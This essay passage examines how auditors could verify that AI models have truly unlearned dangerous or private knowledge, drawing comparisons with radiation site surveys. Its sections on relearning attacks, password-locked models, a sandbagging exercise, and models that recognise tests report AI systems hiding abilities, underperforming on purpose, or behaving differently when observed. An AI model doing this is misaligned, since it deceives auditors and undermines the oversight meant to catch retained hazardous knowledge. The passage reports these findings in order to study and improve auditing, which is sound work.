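Relearning tests use this delay. Hsu and colleagues made image models forget half the pictures in one class, then trained them on those pictures again. They counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the error on the deleted pictures was within 5 percent of the original model's. The table includes four of the unlearning methods and shows, for each, the average gap between its model and a retrained one on four standard scores.

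| Model | Average gap from retrained model, points | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 17.3 |
| RURK | 2.65 | More than 30 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.71 | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 4.84 | More than 30 |
| SSD | 20.65 | 7.3 |

RURK (the paper's own method) and NegGrad+ have almost identical standard scores, but the NegGrad+ model relearned the pictures in one epoch. The SSD result is harder to interpret, because the retrained model's relearning time had a standard deviation of 6.7 epochs over three runs. The two models that needed more than 30 epochs took longer to relearn the pictures than a model that had never seen them. A regulator concerned with misuse may welcome that, but it also shows that the two models are not equivalent to a retrained model.

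Further training can bring back removed knowledge even when the training text doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that had unlearned some of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark and were then trained on harmless text without the forgotten answers. With one unlearning method, training on one kind of harmless text brought nothing back even after many steps, while another kind brought back the forgotten words after a few. An auditor who used only the first kind would have reported that the unlearning had worked. The unlearning method that suppressed the answers soonest was also much easier to reverse than the other two.

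Comparisons between unlearning methods can also mislead when the models start from different scores. A model that rises from 25 to 45 percent during relearning has gained more than one that rises from 40 to 50, but its final score is lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that had almost the same score before relearning, and tests them afterward on questions left out of the relearning data.

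### Models that never learned the material

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed the documents most likely to concern dual-use biology, about 8 percent of a training set, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to teach these models the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with defenses added after the initial training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those added defenses, circuit breaking, but did not teach the filtered models any of the missing biology.

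This result comes close to a stated detection limit because it specifies the effort that failed. But the effort was modest. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which costs on the order of $100 at a few dollars an hour. The result gives little assurance about an attacker with a thousand times that budget.

The filtered models could also use dangerous facts that someone supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two defenses complemented each other. But no defense resisted an attack that combined further training with supplied facts. An auditor who tested the two attacks only separately could have passed a model that failed when they were combined.

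O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, where random guessing scores 25, so a model can appear to have knowledge it lacks. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model rated each answer separately. One kind of attempt to recover the knowledge raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not in this version, which suggests that the models had learned test-taking tricks rather than biology.

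Rathi and Radford directly compared filtering with unlearning. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much medical text each needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the unlearned model needed a thirteenth as much as a model trained with medical tokens removed. The unlearned model started with a much higher error on medical text, so judging by initial error would have wrongly identified it as the more ignorant model. The unlearning method was RMU, which left the least residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues. The two studies used different models and material, but a low probe reading evidently does not guarantee slow relearning.

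Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report the most troubling result for a certifier in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were practically the same, even on Korean text. Tests of those outputs would have shown it to be equivalent to a model that had never seen Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

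A model that started from random weights and was trained on the same imitation task relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training a new model to imitate another is called distillation, and here it passed on the behavior without the hidden knowledge. It also worked when the imitated model had unlearned Korean, though not always as well. A version that needs less compute partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting afresh, and it matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. On the WMDP benchmark, where Lee and colleagues could do much less retraining, this version lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 5 points.

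Two models can give the same outputs but retain different knowledge, depending on how the developer made them. A verified record showing that a model started from random weights, and what it then trained on, would give the auditor information that can't be obtained from the model's answers.

### Recovery or fresh learning

If an auditor trains a model on virology and it then answers virology questions, she may have taught it the knowledge that had been removed. A site survey does not have this problem, because measuring a site does not put back the cobalt that a crew hauled away. Researchers have several ways to deal with it when testing models.

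One is to train a model that never held the knowledge in exactly the same way and compare the effort:

savings = 1 − (effort for the unlearned model ÷ effort for the never-exposed model)

In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model took 17.3 epochs and the NegGrad+ model took one, a savings of 94 percent. A model that had truly forgotten would have savings near zero.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this measure to speech models that learned German and then switched to another language, as some internationally adopted children do. These models relearned German faster than models with no earlier language. They also relearned it faster than models that had started with English, so general practice with languages could not explain the advantage. To locate the trace, the researchers swapped parts of these models with parts of models that had never been trained on German. Swapping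 the earliest layers removed most of the advantage.

An auditor who has no never-exposed model for comparison can train the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others. If she trains it on 50 people's birthdays and it then correctly gives the birthdays of another 50, it must have already contained those, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's.

Scientific facts are less clear-cut, since a capable model may derive a missing step from what it still knows. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) offers weak evidence of this. When researchers barred four models from naming 20 well-known algorithms, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of algorithms the models could produce fell only from 98.8 to 92.5 percent. These models still held the knowledge, so the experiment shows that they could reach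 it in several ways. It does not show that a model without the knowledge could rediscover it.

Whether further training revived an old ability or taught a new one matters more for some harms than for others. A patient who asked for her record to be removed has a complaint only if the model kept it. An attacker seeking weapons knowledge doesn't care which happened, so the regulator needs to know the total effort of getting that knowledge from the model, and how much less it is than with a model that never held the knowledge.

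### Planting known facts

The NRC tested surveyors by hiding radiation sources and counting how many they found. An auditor of AI models could calibrate her methods in a similar way:

1. Invent a set of facts and train copies of a model on them, repeating some facts a few times and others hundreds of times.
2. Unlearn the facts in some copies, and keep other copies that never saw them.
3. Give the auditor the copies without saying which is which, and fix her budget of time and computing.
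4. Record what share of the planted facts she finds at each level of repetition, and how often she reports a fact in a copy that never held it.

The auditor's detection limit would be the lowest level of repetition at which she finds 95 percent of the facts. To show this with 95 percent confidence, she would have to find 59 out of 59, because an auditor who finds 95 percent on average would do that only 4.8 percent of the time. If the plan allows one miss, she would have to test 93 facts.

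No published experiment seems to include all four steps. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) comes closest. Researchers planted a secret in a small model, edited the model to suppress it, and tried three ways of finding it. A probe identified it perfectly. Fifty steps of training on other text never raised the probability of the secret above 0.3 percent, no higher than in a model with random weights. Training on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps, depending on the edit, compared with two for the unedited model. This last result is weak evidence on its own, because a model that never held the secret might also learn it quickly.

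The researchers knew the second method's clean result was wrong because they had planted the secret. An auditor who had tried only that method on an ordinary model could not have known.

Other researchers have trained models to hide whole abilities. In 2024, researchers at Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability without the password. In a 2025 exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell them from models that were simply weak. Further training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the weak models too, which made them look like models trained to underperform.

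Calibration with planted facts would hold only for knowledge similar to what the researchers planted. A fact learned in a short burst of training may be easier to find or remove than one learned from hundreds of documents. The NRC's scan limits are similarly calculated for one standard patch of contamination.

### Models that recognize a test

Surveying soil doesn't change its radioactivity, but testing a language model might change its behavior, because models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. In a 2025 study, researchers gave models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. Given a random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could appear to have forgotten something it still uses elsewhere.

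People who survey soil do react to inspection, as the crews at Hunters Point did, so the contrast with nuclear sites is smaller than it seems. An auditor of an AI model can use the same remedies, which are unannounced checks and a search for inconsistent data. She can write prompts that resemble real use, keep them secret from the developer, and compare the answers with the results of a probe.

She can also use methods that depend less on the model's cooperation. A probe reads the model's internal representations, regardless of how the model answers. Training on correct examples changes the weights directly, and in the AI Security Institute's exercise it worked on models that were underperforming on purpose. A developer could still train a model to defeat either method. But deliberate evasion isn't needed to explain the unlearning failures in this section, because the models kept the knowledge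 and showed no sign of having recognized a test.

### One successful prompt

Surveyors can use an area factor to allow a higher concentration of radioactivity in a small patch, but no such allowance applies to a prompt that extracts dangerous knowledge. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a working prompt, a million independent attempts will almost certainly find one, and everyone who copies it can then succeed on the first try.

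A discrete radioactive particle is a closer comparison to dangerous knowledge than a patch of contamination is, but the particle can harm only the person who encounters it. For dangerous knowledge, a regulator could drop averages and set a minimum for the effort required by the easiest successful attempt. Lee and colleagues took a similar approach in reporting their relearning results, using whichever learning rate recovered the most at each point.

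Even the worst result from a set of recovery attempts shows only what those attempts could recover. Mazhar and Galhotra retrained a heart disease model without data on smoking, and by two standard measures smoking no longer had any influence. Their own test showed that it still affected predictions through blood pressure and body mass index. They acknowledge that passing every test doesn't prove that nothing remains.

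How the developer releases the model also matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block prompts that recover removed knowledge as it learns of them, and can watch for people searching for new ones. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can train the model further in private.

### Worst-case training before release

The closest existing practice to such an audit is a test that some developers run before they publish a model's weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included tasks related to creating threats, and the model could browse the web. OpenAI reported that the resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed model it had rated below its High threshold in both fields. The resulting model might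 have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open models.

This test avoids several of the problems above. It measured what the model could do after an attack, so it doesn't matter whether the training recovered knowledge or taught it anew. It also combined further training with outside information, the combination that defeated every defense O'Brien and colleagues tried.

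OpenAI's test has weaknesses that surveyors would recognize. OpenAI did the training itself, though outside experts reviewed the work. The equivalent of a confirmatory survey would be to give an independent team the weights and its own budget. OpenAI also compared the model with other open models, so the background level for comparison can rise with each release. Nobody has calibrated the test by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether the same training recovers it.

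A worst-case test also loses value over time. If an auditor spends $100,000 on computing without recovering the knowledge, and the price of computing halves every year, an attacker could repeat the attempt three years later for $12,500, probably with better methods. Published weights stay the same but become cheaper to attack, whereas a site contaminated with cobalt-60 becomes safer after its release as the cobalt decays. A certificate for published weights would therefore need a date and a stated budget, and the regulator would have to decide before release how many years of cheaper attacks it should cover.
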